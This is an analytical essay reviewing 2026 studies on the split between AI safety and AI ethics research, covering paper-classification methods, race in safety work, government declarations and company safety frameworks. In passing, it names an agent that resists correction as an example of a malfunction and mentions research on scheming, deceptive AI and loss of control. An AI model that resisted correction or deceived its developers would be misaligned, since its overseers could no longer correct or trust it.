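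The labels can also misclassify papers. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on testing a hiring filter for racial bias could be labelled mixed even if it had nothing to do with future agents. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, but they still relied on keywords to decide which side the remaining papers belonged to.

The study was published at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller welcomed the venue, but they had pointed out in the earlier version that its call for papers still put safety and ethics into separate tracks.

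### What the papers say about the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to read 3,555 papers. These include every paper from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 and a similar number of safety papers, many of them preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Kasirzadeh had earlier argued that many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe.

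The model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the authors discussed the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far they brought both fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, which gives four possible combinations:

| Engagement | Integration | Name | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
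|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Low | High | Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Listing two concerns side by side in a policy document resembles compartmentalized coexistence, in which researchers bring in the other field's subjects but avoid the disagreements. Critical bridging is close to integration. Few researchers did either, and more of those who did placed the concerns side by side than worked out how they were related.

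Sixty percent of safety papers and 75 percent of ethics papers never mentioned the other field. Safety papers that did mention ethics usually did so in passing. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, and some argued that talk of losing control assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack.

These numbers depend heavily on judgement. When the researchers first scored 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it also makes the final agreement less independent.

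The rules were also strict. A paper on a shared problem did not count as engagement unless it discussed the other field as a field, and showing that a technical weakness leads to discrimination was not enough to count as integration. A paper explaining Google's "gorilla" error as a case of distributional shift could therefore end up among the 95.4 percent, even though Amodei used that example to connect the two fields. The figure shows that researchers rarely discuss each other's positions, but they may still work on related problems.

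Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a good deal of overlap when they sorted the papers by subject. Researchers in both fields study what happens when data changes after training. Safety researchers mostly ask whether the system still performs well, and ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. Both also study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and ways for a machine to learn what people value.

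Most of the work joining the two is about how AI systems learn values. About 31 percent of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25 percent with reward models (systems that learn to score an AI's behaviour from people's preferences). Each topic appeared in roughly 10 percent of the disengaged papers. The bridging researchers took a safety method and asked an ethical question about it, such as whose values it should teach. IEEE's two committees had answered that question separately in 2016.

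By contrast, none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attacks or unusual inputs, a subject of 20 percent of the disengaged ones. This is unfortunate because technical safeguards can conflict with fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, for example, that a method for making language models less toxic can also make them treat marginalised groups worse. They also cite a proof that a system that is both robust and private is harder to learn than one that is only robust or only private. A developer who wants all of these properties may have to give up some of one to get another, and needs researchers from both fields to find out how much.

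### Race in safety research

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) look at the division from the point of view of the people harmed. They argue that anti-Black racism should count as a safety problem, and that adopting the usual definition of AI safety means deciding in advance whose suffering is a catastrophe and whose is merely "bias". To test this, they had language models classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

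Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. That year they overtook the 1,213 ethics papers. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the whole period, and their share stayed between 5 and 7 percent. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, however, their share fell to 4.2 percent in 2025. This bears on the argument that long-term concerns take attention away from present harms, but the figures can't show how much faster ethics research might have grown if safety research had stayed small.

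The two fields also use different evidence:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

ProPublica needed arrest records to examine COMPAS, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed hospital records to examine the health-care algorithm. Safety researchers rarely use such evidence, partly because many of them study models before deployment. This also means that they would have missed the problems in both systems.

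Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none mentions Black communities. This result is weaker than it sounds because Silva and Oduro told the models to classify most papers on social bias as ethics, so the papers most likely to discuss race were not in the safety group. They acknowledge the problem and offer other measures that avoid it. The most convincing is based on the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their label. Only 3 of their abstracts describe racial harm in the language of safety.

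Some of those 254 papers are about harm that safety measures cause. Developers use classifiers to detect toxic language and training methods to make models less offensive, but researchers found that several of these measures worked badly for people of colour, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that treats someone's ordinary way of speaking as abuse both fails as a safety measure and discriminates. Yet the researchers framed and published this work as ethics, so a safety engineer who read only safety papers might never learn of these failures.

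Silva and Oduro blame the origins of AI safety for the gap, drawing on Gebru and Torres's argument about eugenics. Their data do not test that explanation. Differences in training, funding and conferences could also produce the gap, as could researchers' habit of citing people they already know.

They also found that 72 percent of safety papers were about interpretability, attacks on models to find weaknesses, or alignment training. Only 1.3 percent, or 28 papers, were about control of AI that may be working against its developers, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), had also found that safety researchers study a much wider range of risks than existential ones. Conference papers are an incomplete record of the field, since safety researchers publish a lot in preprints and blog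 posts. But much of their conference work concerns models that people already use, which suggests that the fields are no longer separated mainly by whether they study present or future AI.

### Later official texts

Governments were less free than researchers to ignore either subject, and their texts usually mention both. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration lists fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues governments need to address. It later warns of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not, and of problems in controlling these models and aligning them with what people intend.

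The governments then set an agenda of jointly identifying the risks of these "frontier" models, studying those risks and developing policies for them. Bias mitigation could be removed from the earlier list without changing any of that work, just as the passages on superintelligence could have been removed from the 2016 White House report. Seven years after that report, the two concerns had nearly swapped in priority, but they were no more closely connected.

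The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also helped write the Montreal Declaration, but this does not show that the declaration influenced the report.

Roytburg and Miller criticise the January 2025 edition for concentrating on technical control and existential risk and largely neglecting bias. That is too harsh, because the edition has a section on bias, which it groups under malfunctions with unreliable systems and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller make the opposite complaint about UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. In their view, it gives good guidance on fairness but offers few technical solutions and does not deal with long-term catastrophes.

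The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Silva and Oduro. This sorts harms by how they come about instead of when. An agent that resists correction would count as a malfunction, and so would a photo program that mislabels Black people. The malfunctions heading comes closer to naming a common cause than anything in the Bletchley text, but it doesn't cover COMPAS, which produced the scores its makers intended.

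How people respond to a risk may matter more than the heading it is listed under. Many developers of the most capable models have published safety frameworks. Under these, a company tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if it has, must add safeguards before going further. New York passed a law in 2025 requiring developers of frontier models to have such frameworks.

Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks mostly cover the same three dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most do not require a developer to act on evidence of discrimination, such as tests showing that a model gave worse answers to Black users about jobs or housing. Other company policies or the law might require action, but they would not delay the model in the same way.

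They found two exceptions. Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee for a compulsory review, so a finding of discrimination leads to a required step, much as a finding of dangerous ability does. Because the discrimination must be "unlawful", Nvidia doesn't have to choose its own measure of fairness, but the trigger then depends on the law of the country where someone uses the model.
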